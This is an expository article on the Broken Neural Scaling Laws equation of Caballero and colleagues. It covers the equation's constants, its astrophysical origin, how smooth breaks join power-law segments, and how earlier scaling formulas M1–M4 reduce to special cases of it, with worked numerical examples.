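# The smoothly broken power law in Broken Neural Scaling Laws

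## The equation and the curves it was made to describe

Broken Neural Scaling Laws (BNSL) is an equation for how the measured performance of an artificial neural network changes as one quantity grows, such as the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the computation used for training. It joins several power laws end to end, with a smooth bend at each join. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* so that developers could fit the curve to small, cheap training runs and estimate how well a much larger run should perform. Developers need such estimates because the method that performs best at small scale is often not the best at large scale.

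Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta and Irina Rish worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and David Krueger at the University of Cambridge. They released *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* as a preprint in October 2022 and presented an early version at the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. In the workshop abstract, they reported that the equation's prediction error was, on average, 0.86 times that of the previous best formula. They published the full paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in May 2023. In the conference abstract, they left out the average and named many more kinds of task, including video, robotics and molecules.

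### Power laws, log-log plots and the limit

A scaling curve is a plot of a performance measure y against one quantity x that someone increases. In the slides for their ICLR talk, Caballero and colleagues say the quantities they tried as x include compute, number of parameters, training set size, input length, and number of training steps. Their choices of y include error rates, the Elo ratings of game-playing programs, and cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the right answer.

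The simplest scaling curve is a power law, y = b x^(-c). Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, if y = x^(-0.3), multiplying x by 10 roughly halves y, because 10^(-0.3) is about 0.50. So y is 1 at x = 1, 0.50 at x = 10, 0.25 at x = 100 and 0.13 at x = 1,000. On ordinary axes this curve falls steeply and then looks flat. On a log-log plot, where equal distances along either axis represent equal ratios, the same points lie on a straight line with slope -c, here -0.3, because log y = log b - c log x.

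Most performance measures cannot fall to zero. For example, no model predicts the next word of a text with certainty, so cross-entropy stays above zero. Adding a constant a to the power law accounts for this: y = a + b x^(-c). As x grows without bound, b x^(-c) shrinks to zero and y approaches a, its limit. With a = 0.2, the example above becomes 1.20, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.33 at the same four x values. These numbers no longer lie on a straight line in a log-log plot, since the slope starts at -0.25 and weakens to about -0.12 by x = 1,000. Subtracting 0.2 from each value restores the straight line.

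### Three shapes that one power law misses

A power law in dataset size, model size or compute usually fits a network's loss on the kind of data it was trained on. Caballero and colleagues built their equation for cases that a power law does not fit.

Some curves are flat at first and fall only later. On a test with four answers per question, a model that has learned nothing useful gets 75 percent wrong, and doubling a tiny training set may not change that. A power law cannot describe this shape because its slope is the same everywhere on a log-log plot. The limit a flattens the curve only at the right-hand end, where x is large, so it cannot produce the flat stretch at the left.

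Other curves drop suddenly. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Near 415 examples, the curve changes from one power law to a steeper one. On linear axes it has an inflection point, where it stops bending downward and starts bending upward. A falling power law, with or without a limit, bends upward along its whole length and drops fastest at its left end, so it can't describe a curve that falls slowly at first and then suddenly drops.

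The third shape, double descent, reverses direction. Test performance improves as the model or the training set grows, then gets worse for a while, then improves again. Caballero and colleagues took their examples from measurements of language-translation transformers that Nakkiran and colleagues published in 2021. In one example, x is the width of the network, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each piece of text. The expression b x^(-c) either falls for all x or rises for all x, depending on the signs of b and c, and adding a constant does not change this. M1 to M4, the four earlier formulas that Caballero and colleagues compare with their own, cannot reverse direction either.

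### The equation and its constants

BNSL keeps the limit and the first power law, and multiplies the power law by one extra factor for each change of slope:

y = a + b x^(-c0) × ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(-c_i f_i), with the product running over i = 1, ..., n

Each factor is close to 1 when x is far below d_i and behaves like another power law when x is far above it. A segment is a stretch of the curve that approximately follows a single power law, and a break is the transition between two neighbouring segments.

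| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of breaks; the curve has n + 1 segments |
| a | Limit that y approaches as x grows without bound |
| b | Height of the first segment: the value of y - a where that segment, extended if necessary, crosses x = 1 |
| c0 | Steepness of the first segment, which has slope -c0 on a log-log plot |
| c_i | Change of steepness at break i; a positive value makes the next segment fall faster, or rise more slowly |
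| d_i | Value of x at the centre of break i |
| f_i | Sharpness constant of break i; a small value gives a sharp break, a large value a gradual one |

Whoever fits the curve first chooses n, the number of breaks, and then fits a, b and c0 to the data, plus a c, a d and an f for each break. That makes 3n + 3 constants, or six for one break and nine for two. Caballero and colleagues point out that, with enough breaks, the equation can fit any smooth curve in one variable. A close fit to known points is therefore weak evidence for the equation, and predicting points beyond them is a harder test.

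When n = 0, the equation has no extra factors and reduces to a + b x^(-c0), the power law with a limit described above.

The three awkward shapes correspond to particular settings of the constants. For a flat start at random guessing, c_0 is 0 and b is the guessing performance minus a. If guessing gives an error of 0.75 and the limit is 0.05, b is 0.70, and the curve stays near 0.75 until x approaches the first break. The drop in four-digit addition requires a large c_1 and a small f_1. Double descent requires two breaks at which the steepness changes in opposite directions. For example, if a = 0, b = 1, c_0 = 0.5, c_1 = -0.8 and c_2 = 0.9, with very sharp breaks at x = 100 and x = 1,000, the three segments have slopes of -0.5, +0.3 and -0.6. The value of y falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.10 at x = 100, rises to 0.20 at x = 1,000 and falls to 0.05 at x = 10,000.

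Because that example has a limit of zero, its segments are straight in a plot of y. In general, the straight segments belong to y - a. Caballero and colleagues set a to zero before taking logarithms in their appendix, and they subtract it before splitting a curve into segments. A plot of y can level off at the right without a break there, because y is getting close to a. For a measure that should rise, such as accuracy, a can serve as a ceiling. In that case, b is negative and the straight segments belong to a - y.

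Beyond the last break, y - a follows a power law with exponent -(c0 + c_1 + ... + c_n), so the curve approaches the constant a only if that sum is positive. If the sum is zero, the curve levels off at a value other than a, and if it is negative, the curve keeps moving away from a.

### Origin in astrophysics

Caballero and colleagues write that they tried the smoothly broken power law on neural networks because it is common in astrophysics, where it describes a variety of physical phenomena. Their example is a measurement of cosmic rays that Ambrosi, An and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2017, in *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum of electrons*.

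The measurement came from the Dark Matter Particle Explorer (DAMPE), a satellite launched in December 2015. In about 530 days it recorded some 1.5 million electrons and positrons with energies above 25 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). High-energy particles are rarer than low-energy ones, and the flux Φ, the rate at which particles of a given energy E arrive, falls roughly as a power law in E. The team fitted two formulas to the range from 55 to 2,630 GeV. The first was a single power law, and the second was

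Φ = Φ0 (E/100 GeV)^(-γ1) × (1 + (E/E_b)^(-(γ1 - γ2)/Δ))^(-Δ)

Here γ1 and γ2 are the exponents below and above the break, E_b is the energy of the break, and Δ, which the team fixed at 0.1, sets its smoothness. The fit put the break at 914 ± 98 GeV, with the exponent rising from 3.09 to 3.92. The team compared the formulas using chi-squared, a measure of misfit that should be close to the number of degrees of freedom (data points minus adjustable constants) when a formula is adequate. Chi-squared was 70.2 with 20 degrees of freedom for the single power law and 23.3 with 18 for the broken one. Ambrosi and colleagues reported a preference for a break of 6.6 standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

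At about 1,861 GeV, DAMPE measured a flux of 1.07 × 10^(-8) particles per square metre per second per steradian per GeV, with a statistical error of 0.22 × 10^(-8). The fitted single power law gives 1.74 × 10^(-8), and the fitted broken power law gives 1.07 × 10^(-8). Agreement this close is partly luck, and measurements at other energies scatter more widely around the broken power law.

Astronomers also have the formula ready-made in software. Astropy's *SmoothlyBrokenPowerLaw1D*, part of a widely used Python library for astronomy, computes

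f(x) = A (x/x_b)^(-α1) × (½ (1 + (x/x_b)^(1/Δ)))^((α1 - α2)Δ)

The factor of one half is a convenience that makes A the height of the curve at the break. Renaming the constants in both astronomical formulas turns them into BNSL with one break and a limit of zero.

| BNSL, n = 1 | Ambrosi and colleagues | Astropy |
|---|---|---|
| x | E | x |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | Φ0 × (100 GeV)^γ1 | A × x_b^α1 × 2^(c_1 f_1) |
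| c0 | γ1 | α1 |
| c_1 | γ2 - γ1 | α2 - α1 |
| d_1 | E_b | x_b |
| f_1 | Δ/(γ2 - γ1) | Δ |

The last row is easy to misread because Δ has a different meaning in each formula. In Astropy, Δ equals the sharpness constant f_1. In the cosmic-ray formula, Δ is the product of c_1 and f_1, so the DAMPE fit, with c_1 = 0.83 and Δ = 0.1, has an f_1 of about 0.12. The *Smooth broken power law spectral model* in Gammapy, a Python package for gamma-ray astronomy, follows the cosmic-ray version but writes β for Δ.

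The choice between the two versions matters for curves that reverse direction. When Δ is positive, the cosmic-ray formula can only get steeper at its break. Entering a γ2 smaller than γ1 swaps the roles of the two exponents, so the curve still steepens. BNSL, like Astropy's version, sets the size of the slope change separately from its sharpness, so c_1 can take either sign while f_1 stays positive. Double descent needs both signs because the curve turns upward and then back down.

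BNSL adds to these formulas the limit a and a product that allows any number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues credit Hernandez and colleagues with an earlier formula equivalent to BNSL with one break and no limit. It has five constants, and the limit would be the sixth. Hernandez and colleagues wrote it down in 2021 while studying how fine-tuning (further training on a new task) depends on model size. They reached it by combining two other scaling laws, mentioned it in passing and did not fit it to any data.

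## How smooth breaks join power-law segments

Each bend in a BNSL curve comes from one factor of the product, (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c f), written here without subscripts. The factor depends on x only through (x/d)^(1/f), which is close to zero when x is well below d and very large when x is well above it.

Well below d, the bracket is 1 plus something negligible, so the whole factor is close to 1 and the first power law, b x^(-c0), carries on undisturbed. Well above d, the 1 is the negligible part, and the factor becomes

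((x/d)^(1/f))^(-c f) = (x/d)^(-c)

because 1/f times -c f is -c. This cancellation is why f appears twice in the equation. If f appeared only inside the bracket, changing the sharpness of a bend would also change the slope after it.

For example, let c = 0.5, d = 10^6 and f = 0.5. At x = 10^5 the factor is 0.998. At x = 10^7 it is 0.3154, close to the 0.3162 given by the pure power law (x/d)^(-0.5). The factor therefore barely changes the curve at a tenth of the break point and adds almost exactly -0.5 to the slope at ten times the break point.

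### Logarithms and the local slope

Taking logarithms, as Caballero and colleagues do in their appendix, turns the product into a sum. With a on the left-hand side, the result holds for any limit:

ln(y - a) = ln b - c0 ln x - Σ c_i f_i ln(1 + e^((ln x - ln d_i)/f_i))

Machine-learning researchers call ln(1 + e^u) the softplus function. PyTorch's documentation describes it as a smooth approximation to ReLU, the function that equals 0 for negative u and u for positive u. The two functions are close when u is far from 0. PyTorch's version, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βu)), adds a constant β, and a larger β makes the bend tighter. Setting β = 1/f and u = ln x - ln d gives exactly the term that BNSL multiplies by c. So on a log-log plot, each break subtracts c times a curve that is nearly flat well to the left of d and has a slope of nearly 1 well to the right.

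*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends BNSL to several quantities that change at once. It also points out that the logarithmic form is a neural network with one hidden layer, which has one softplus unit per break, and a direct connection from input to output that contributes the term -c0 ln x. A standard theorem about such networks explains why the equation, with enough breaks, can fit any smooth positive curve over a bounded range.

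The slope comes from differentiating with respect to ln x. The derivative of f ln(1 + e^(u/f)) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(-u/f)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at u = 0. Therefore

local slope = -c0 - Σ c_i / (1 + e^(-(ln x - ln d_i)/f_i))

Each fraction is the share of break i's slope change that is complete at x, and it also equals 1/(1 + (d_i/x)^(1/f_i)). The 2026 paper contains the same formula for several quantities.

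This is the slope of log(y - a). On a log-log plot of y itself, the slope is multiplied by (y - a)/y. If y is 0.18 and a is 0.10, a local slope of -0.5 becomes about -0.22.

### What the sharpness constant measures

At x = d the logistic function is one half, so half of the slope change has taken place for any f. The completed share is 10 percent at x = d/9^f and 90 percent at x = d × 9^f. The middle 80 percent of the change therefore happens as x grows by a factor of 81^f, or about 1.9 f powers of ten. That factor is 1.55 for f = 0.1, 9 for f = 0.5, 81 for f = 1 and 6,561 for f = 2. By a similar rule of thumb in Astropy, the slope changes within about Δ powers of ten on either side of the break, where Δ is the same as f. That window holds 82 percent of the change by the formula above.

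The height of the curve at the break depends on c as well. A sharp corner would have y - a = b d^(-c0) at x = d. The smooth curve has that value times 2^(-c f), because the bracket equals 2 there. The ratio between the curve and the corner is furthest from 1 at the break and approaches 1 symmetrically on both sides, reaching 1.1^(-c f) at f powers of ten from the break. The curve passes below the corner if c is positive and above it if c is negative.

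As f approaches zero, 2^(-c f) approaches 1, the width of the window shrinks to zero, and the curve approaches a sharp corner. The equation is undefined at f = 0 because it contains 1/f. Very small values of f can also cause overflow in software, where (x/d)^(1/f) exceeds the largest number the usual format can store. Astropy keeps Δ above 0.001 to avoid this. PyTorch switches to the straight line once βu exceeds 20, where the line and the curve differ by about 2 × 10^(-9).

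A classifier that starts at random guessing shows how much f affects the error y. Let x be the number of training examples. Suppose guessing gives an error of 0.9 and the error approaches 0.1 as x grows. Then a = 0.1, b = 0.8 and c0 = 0. Let c1 = 0.5 and d = 10^6. The table gives y for a sharp corner and for three values of f.

| x | Corner | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.827 |
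| 10^5 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.708 |
| 5 × 10^5 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.569 |
| 10^6 | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.773 | 0.500 |
| 2 × 10^6 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.431 |
| 10^7 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.352 | 0.292 |
| 10^8 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.173 |

With f = 0.1, the curve differs visibly from a sharp corner only close to the break. With f = 2, the error has dropped to 0.827 by a hundredth of d, and the middle 80 percent of the slope change runs from about 12,000 to 81 million examples. Someone who measured this curve only between 10^4 and 10^8 examples would see no flat start, even though the equation's first segment has slope zero. The curves in all four columns end up on the same power law.

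Some fitted breaks are very sharp. In *Code Release for "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (BNSL) paper*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) list the constants c0 = 0.055, c1 = 5.66, d = 612.6 and f = 0.059 for their four-digit addition experiment. With these values, the middle 80 percent of the slope change falls between about 538 and 698 training examples. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* places the break at around 415 examples, well below the fitted d. Only 0.14 percent of the change has occurred by then, but the change is so large that the local slope has already moved from -0.055 to -0.063, so 415 is best read as the start of the bend.

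The cosmic-ray break that Ambrosi and colleagues measured has an f of about 0.12, so the middle 80 percent of the change in slope falls between roughly 700 and 1,190 GeV. Only four of their energy bins have mean energies in that range, which is too few to determine how rounded the break is.

Sharpness also affects how early a break can be detected. In the comments on an interview, *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a reader objected that nobody can use the equation to predict when the next break will come. Caballero replied that this is possible if the f of that break is large enough, though only with a very large number of repeated training runs, and impossible if f is small. The local slope formula supports this. At one tenth of d, a break with f = 1 has completed 9 percent of its slope change, which careful measurement might detect. With f = 0.5 it has completed 1 percent,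 and with f = 0.1 only one part in ten billion, far below the noise of any real experiment.

### Width and depth as separate settings

The constant f sets the width of a break on the log x axis, and the product c f sets how far the curve stays from the corner. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, the letter f stands for the product, like Δ in the cosmic-ray formula, so a reader cannot carry values of f from one paper to the other. For a single quantity x, the 2026 version of the factor is

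(1 + (x^c/d)^|1/f|)^(-f)

For a break that steepens a falling curve, c is the same constant as in BNSL, and the new d is the old d raised to the power c. The absolute value keeps the exponent inside the bracket positive, and the sign of the new f determines whether the curve steepens or flattens.

In the 2026 paper, Caballero and colleagues also tested whether sharpness needs its own constant. They trained a small network on a sparse parity task, in which the answer depends on only 4 of 40 input bits, and varied more than one quantity at once. They fitted the results once with the new f free and once with it fixed at 1, which ties the width of the bend to the size of the slope change. In one part of the range, the formula fitted and predicted poorly with f fixed but did well with f free. The test covers only one task, but it is direct evidence that some bends are sharper or more gradual than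 their change of slope would suggest.

### Joining several breaks

Since logarithms turn the product into a sum, the slope changes add up. The first segment has slope -c0, the second -(c0 + c_1), the third -(c0 + c_1 + c_2), and so on. To find the height of a segment, replace every factor whose break lies to the left by its power law, (x/d_i)^(-c_i), and every other factor by 1. Caballero and colleagues write the result for three breaks as a chain, in which each segment starts at the height where the one before it ended:

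- Segment 1: b x^(-c0)
- Segment 2: b d_1^(-c0) × (x/d_1)^(-(c0 + c_1))
- Segment 3: b d_1^(-c0) × (d_2/d_1)^(-(c0 + c_1)) × (x/d_2)^(-(c0 + c_1 + c_2))
- Segment 4: b d_1^(-c0) × (d_2/d_1)^(-(c0 + c_1)) × (d_3/d_2)^(-(c0 + c_1 + c_2)) × (x/d_3)^(-(c0 + c_1 + c_2 + c_3))

These formulas for y - a contain none of the sharpness constants. They describe the curve with every smooth bend replaced by a sharp corner.

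The opening figure of the BNSL paper shows such a decomposition, and the released code contains its constants. The first segment has slope -0.05. The last column of the table gives the height of the smooth curve at each break, divided by the height of the corner.

| Break | x | Slope after | f | Growth in x over the middle 80 percent | Height relative to corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^6 | -0.54 | 1.1 | 126-fold | 0.69 |
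| 2 | 10^14 | +0.27 | 1.425 | 524-fold | 2.23 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^20 | -1.83 | 0.05 | 1.25-fold | 0.93 |

At the second break, where the curve turns upward, it is more than twice as high as the point where the two straight lines meet. The lines still describe the curve well between the breaks, because neighbouring breaks are at least six powers of ten apart and the widest bend spans fewer than three.

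### When two breaks overlap

Caballero and colleagues say the decomposition can be used when the values of f are not too large. How large they can be depends on the distance between the breaks. A double-descent curve illustrates the case where the breaks are close together.

Let a = 0, b = 10, c_0 = 0.5, c_1 = -0.8 and c_2 = 0.8, with breaks at 10^3 and 10^4. The three segments have slopes of -0.5, +0.3 and -0.5. With perfectly sharp breaks, y falls to 0.316 at x = 1,000, rises to 0.631 at x = 10,000 and then falls again. The next table shows what happens when both breaks have the same f and widen together.

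| f | Steepest upward slope | Low point | High point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | +0.300 | 0.316 at x = 1,000 | 0.631 at x = 10,000 |
| 0.1 | +0.300 | 0.333 at x = 1,052 | 0.598 at x = 9,502 |
| 0.25 | +0.284 | 0.361 at x = 1,136 | 0.553 at x = 8,800 |
| 0.5 | +0.155 | 0.409 at x = 1,341 | 0.488 at x = 7,457 |
| 1 | none (highest slope is -0.084) | none | none |

At f = 0.5, y rises by only 19 percent between its turning points, and the slope stays well below the middle segment's +0.3. The turning points have also moved inward, so d_1 and d_2 no longer mark where the curve changes direction. At f = 1, the curve decreases throughout.

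The value of f at which the rise disappears follows from the local slope formula. The slope is highest halfway between the breaks on the log axis, at x = 3,162. There the first break has completed a share p of its change and the second a share 1 - p, where p = 1/(1 + 10^(-1/(2f))). The local slope is therefore

-0.5 + 0.8p - 0.8(1 - p) = -0.5 + 0.8(2p - 1)

This is positive only if p exceeds 0.8125, which requires f to be below about 0.79. If the breaks were a factor of 100 apart instead of 10, the threshold for f would double to about 1.57.

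*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes BNSL as a smooth piece-wise concatenation of power laws. This description is good when the bends are narrow compared with the gaps between them. When the bends overlap, n is still the number of factors in the equation, but a plot may show fewer than n + 1 segments. Quite different constants can then give nearly the same curve, which makes individual constants hard to determine from data.

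### Why f stays nonnegative

Caballero and colleagues specify nonnegative values of f. A negative f would work in the equation, but it would add no new curves. Taking (x/d)^(1/f) out of the bracket gives

(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c f) = (x/d)^(-c) × (1 + (x/d)^(-1/f))^(-c f)

The last factor is an ordinary break factor with c and f replaced by -c and -f, since (-c)(-f) = cf. The power law (x/d)^(-c) merges with b x^(-c0). So the constants (b, c0, c, d, f) and (b d^c, c0 + c, -c, d, -f) give the same y at every x.

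With a negative f, the factor is close to 1 above the break and acts as a power law below it. For a curve with one break, b and c0 then describe the last segment instead of the first. Each break can be written with a positive or negative f, so a curve with n breaks has 2^n equivalent sets of constants. Requiring every f to be positive leaves only one set, apart from the order in which the breaks are numbered.

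The rule matters when reading the output of a fit. In the fitting scripts that Caballero and colleagues released, a coarse search tries only nonnegative values of f, but the final adjustment is unbounded and could end on a negative one. For instance, a = 0.1, b = 800, c0 = 0.5, c1 = -0.5, d = 10^6 and f = -0.5 give the classifier curve in the f = 0.5 column of the first table, which is flat at an error of 0.9 until it nears a million examples and then falls, even though the values look like those of a curve that starts steep and then flattens.

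## Earlier scaling formulas as special cases

Most formulas that researchers fitted to scaling curves before BNSL are BNSL with some constants held fixed. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) labelled four of the earlier formulas M1 to M4, and Caballero and colleagues kept the labels. M1, M2 and M3 are exact special cases of BNSL. M4 is a special case only when its extra exponent is 0, which turns it into M2, or 1. Below, a, b, c0, c_1, d_1 and f_1 keep their BNSL meanings, and all other letters are constants of the other formulas.

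### M1, M2 and the two versions of M3

M1 is the plain power law, y = βx^(-p), and M2 adds a constant limit a, giving y = a + βx^(-p). Both are BNSL with no breaks. Caballero and colleagues trace M2 to Cortes and colleagues, who related test error to training set size in 1994. They also list the 2020 language-model study by Kaplan and colleagues under M2. However, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's compute law as (C_c/C)^0.050, which is M1 because it has no added constant.

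The choice between M1 and M2 changes the exponent greatly. For the language models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022, Ferbach and colleagues give an exponent of about 0.05 with M1, which has no limit, and 0.154 with M2, where the exponent describes only the part of the loss above the limit.

M3 has one more constant, and the BNSL paper gives M3 in two forms that are not equivalent. In their review of earlier work, Caballero and colleagues write M3 as a power of (x + d) plus a constant and credit it to two papers, but their table of derivatives uses a power of (1/x + d). Each form matches only one of the two papers.

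The first form is the one that Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, used for the error rate of image classifiers as training compute grows: y = a + β(x + δ)^(-p). They added δ because their smallest models did better than a power law predicts. Even a model that always picks the most common class gets some images right, so the error cannot rise without bound as compute shrinks. Taking δ out of the bracket gives

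β(x + δ)^(-p) = βδ^(-p) × (1 + x/δ)^(-p)

This is one break at x = δ with f_1 = 1, and the curve is flat before it.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, used the second form, without an added constant, for the loss of translation models trained on x sentence pairs. Here

β(1/x + γ)^p = βx^(-p) × (1 + γx)^p

This form also has one break with f_1 = 1, but it follows a power law before the break and is flat after it. Bansal and colleagues place the transition at about γx = 1, which is x = d_1. With p = 0.25 and a break at x = 100, the first form has local slopes of -0.002 at x = 1, -0.125 at x = 100 and -0.248 at x = 10,000. The second form has the same slopes in reverse order.

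The translation formula sets f_1 = 1 for a theoretical reason. Earlier work had conjectured that, when data is plentiful, the remaining benefit of more data should shrink as 1/x. After a break that ends in a flat segment, the curve approaches its final level as x^(-1/f_1), so a rate of 1/x requires f_1 = 1. Bansal and colleagues found that rate in their last few data points. They also fitted the curves of five models of different shapes with the same β and p, changing only γ, which in BNSL terms means that the break moved but both slopes stayed the same.

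Caballero and colleagues took their benchmark error figures for M3 from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, whose version of M3 is the translation formula. Those figures therefore do not measure how well a formula with a flat start would have done.

### M4 and its extra exponent

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 for curves that start near random guessing. As a test case, they trained a simple classifier on points from a sphere in 100 dimensions, with 20 percent of the labels wrong. Its error stayed near the level of random guessing at first, then fell quickly, and only later followed a power law towards its limit of 0.2. M2 was accurate only when they discarded the data from before the power law began.

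To cover the whole curve, they wrote the error as a weighted average of the guessing level G and the limit a, with weights that shift towards a as x grows. They then added an exponent α so that α = 0 would give M2:

(y - a)/(G - y)^α = βx^(-k)

For α = 1, solving for y gives

y = a + (G - a) × (1 + x^k/β)^(-1)

This is exactly BNSL with one break, c0 = 0 and c_1 f_1 = 1. The table collects the constants.

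| Formula | a | b | c0 | c_1 | d_1 | f_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | β | p | no break | no break | no break |
| M2 | a | β | p | no break | no break | no break |
| M3, image classifiers | a | βδ^(-p) | 0 | p | δ | 1 |
| M3, translation | 0 | β | p | -p | 1/γ | 1 |
| M4 with α = 1 | a | G - a | 0 | k | β^(1/k) | 1/k |

For other positive values of α, BNSL with one break can match the exponents of M4 at both ends. M4's gap from the guessing level grows as x^(k/α) at small x, and its gap from its limit shrinks as x^(-k) at large x, so matching both exponents requires c_1 = k and f_1 = α/k. Choosing d_1 to make the heights agree at large x then fixes every constant. But at small x, BNSL's gap from the guessing level is α times M4's, so the two curves coincide only if α = 1. If a is instead the guessing level and b is negative, the mismatch moves to large x.

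The gap between M4 and the matched BNSL curve can be large at intermediate x. With G = 1, a = 0, β = 1, k = 1 and α = 2, M4 gives 0.905 at x = 0.01 and the BNSL curve gives 0.826. At x = 1 the values are 0.382 and 0.250, and at x = 10,000 they agree to within 2 percent. BNSL with more breaks can approximate M4 as closely as needed over a bounded range, but M4 is not strictly a special case of BNSL.

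### Turning points and inflection points

None of the four formulas can describe double descent, because none can turn upward after falling. For M1, M2 and M3, Caballero and colleagues show this from the first derivative, which is never zero when x is positive. M4 defines x as a function of y, so each y has only one x, whereas a curve that fell and then rose would have the same y at two values of x.

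The local slope also explains the result for M1 to M3. In a curve with one break, the slope of log(y - a) lies between the slopes of the two segments. In M3, one segment has zero slope and the other has negative slope, so the curve's slope is never positive. BNSL can turn upward because c_1 can be less than -c_0.

The second derivatives of M1, M2 and M3 have no zeros, so these curves bend upward everywhere on linear axes. M4 can have inflection points, which Caballero and colleagues found numerically. For example, with α = 1, β = 1, k = 2, G = 0.75 and a = 0.25, there is an inflection point at x = 1/√3.

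For BNSL with one break, c0 = 0 and positive b and c_1, setting the second derivative to zero gives

x = d_1 × ((1 - f_1)/(f_1(1 + c_1)))^(f_1)

This has a solution with positive x only if f_1 is below 1. The M4 example has c_1 = 2, f_1 = 0.5 and d_1 = 1, for which the formula gives the correct value, 1/√3. M3 for image classifiers has f_1 = 1, so it has no inflection. For the classifier of the previous section, with c_1 = 0.5 and a break at one million examples, the inflection is at about 816,000 examples if f_1 = 0.5 and 1.2 million if f_1 = 0.1, and there is no inflection if f_1 = 2.

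For any positive α, the same calculation shows that M4 has an inflection point exactly when k is greater than α. This agrees with the BNSL condition, since the matched f_1 is α/k.

If c0 is positive, the curve bends upward at very small x, and a sharp break then produces two inflection points. For four-digit addition, Caballero and colleagues fitted constants that include c0 = 0.055, which gives inflection points near 397 and 644 training examples. The first is close to the break, which they place at 415 examples.

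### Sums of power laws

Another common way to give a scaling curve two slopes is to add two power laws. With A and B positive and p greater than q,

Ax^(-p) + Bx^(-q) = Ax^(-p) × (1 + (B/A)x^(p - q))

The right-hand side is BNSL with one break, where b = A, c_0 = p, c_1 = q - p and f_1 = 1/(p - q). The break is at d_1 = (A/B)^(1/(p - q)), where the two terms are equal.

In a sum of two power laws, c_1 f_1 is always -1, so the size of the slope change determines how sharp it is. If the slope changes by 0.5, f_1 must be 2, and the middle 80 percent of the change happens over a 6,561-fold increase in x. A smaller change must be more gradual. A sum of positive terms also cannot make a falling curve steeper as x grows. BNSL removes both restrictions by leaving f_1 free and letting c_1 take either sign.

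A positive limit is the case q = 0. For example, 0.2 + x^(-0.3) can be written either as BNSL with no breaks and a limit of 0.2, or as BNSL with a limit of zero and one very gradual break at x = 214, with f_1 = 3.3. Both descriptions give the same curve, so the curve alone can't show which was intended.

Ferbach and colleagues provide a recent example of a sum. They compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, on language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For the widely used optimizer AdamW, they fitted the loss as

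L = 0.106 + 0.405 C^(-0.211) + 2.68 C^(-0.030)

where C is compute in petaflop-hours, each equal to 3.6 × 10^18 operations. They call this a broken power law, cite BNSL as a precedent and describe a steep early regime followed by a gradual one.

Converting the sum to BNSL gives c_1 = -0.181, f_1 of about 5.5 and a break near C = 3 × 10^(-5). The experiments run from about 0.01 to 200 petaflop-hours, so the break is centred about 300 times below the smallest run. One of the paper's figures lists slightly different constants, which put the break near 5 × 10^(-5). Over the measured range, the local slope goes from about -0.08 to -0.04 and is never close to the steep regime's -0.211. The data show a gently curving line, and the steep regime is an extrapolation to smaller models.

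The second term still improves the fit, raising R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, from 0.9971 for M2 to 0.99996. It also lowers the estimated limit, the best possible loss, from 1.04 to 0.106. Both formulas fit closely, but their estimates of this limit differ by a factor of about ten.

### The fine-tuning formula

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, came closest to BNSL with one break. They trained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do as well without the English. When fine-tuning data was scarce, the answer was roughly kD^αN^β, where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and N the number of parameters. They substituted this into an earlier law for loss as a function of model size and data:

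L ≈ ((N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/(kD^αN^β))^(α_D)

For a fixed D, the bracket is a sum of two power laws in N. Raising it to the power α_D makes c_1 f_1 equal to -α_D instead of -1, which removes the restriction on sharpness. The first segment has slope -α_N, the second has slope -βα_D, and f_1 = 1/(α_N/α_D - β).

This describes a pattern Hernandez and colleagues saw in their experiments. With little Python data, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while models first trained on English kept improving, but more slowly. For models trained from scratch, the second term inside the bracket does not depend on N, so the second segment is flat.

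β was measured as 0.38. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives α_N/α_D in the earlier law as 0.74. This makes f_1 about 2.8, so the middle 80 percent of the slope change spans roughly five powers of ten in model size. This estimate is rough because the two exponents come from different kinds of text.

Besides the missing limit and the lack of any fit, Caballero and colleagues name several differences between Hernandez and colleagues' work and their own. The earlier formula has a break only in model size, while they also apply BNSL to data, compute, training steps and other quantities. Hernandez and colleagues also did not identify the formula as a smoothly broken power law, point out its advantages or consider curves with several breaks.

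### Several quantities at once

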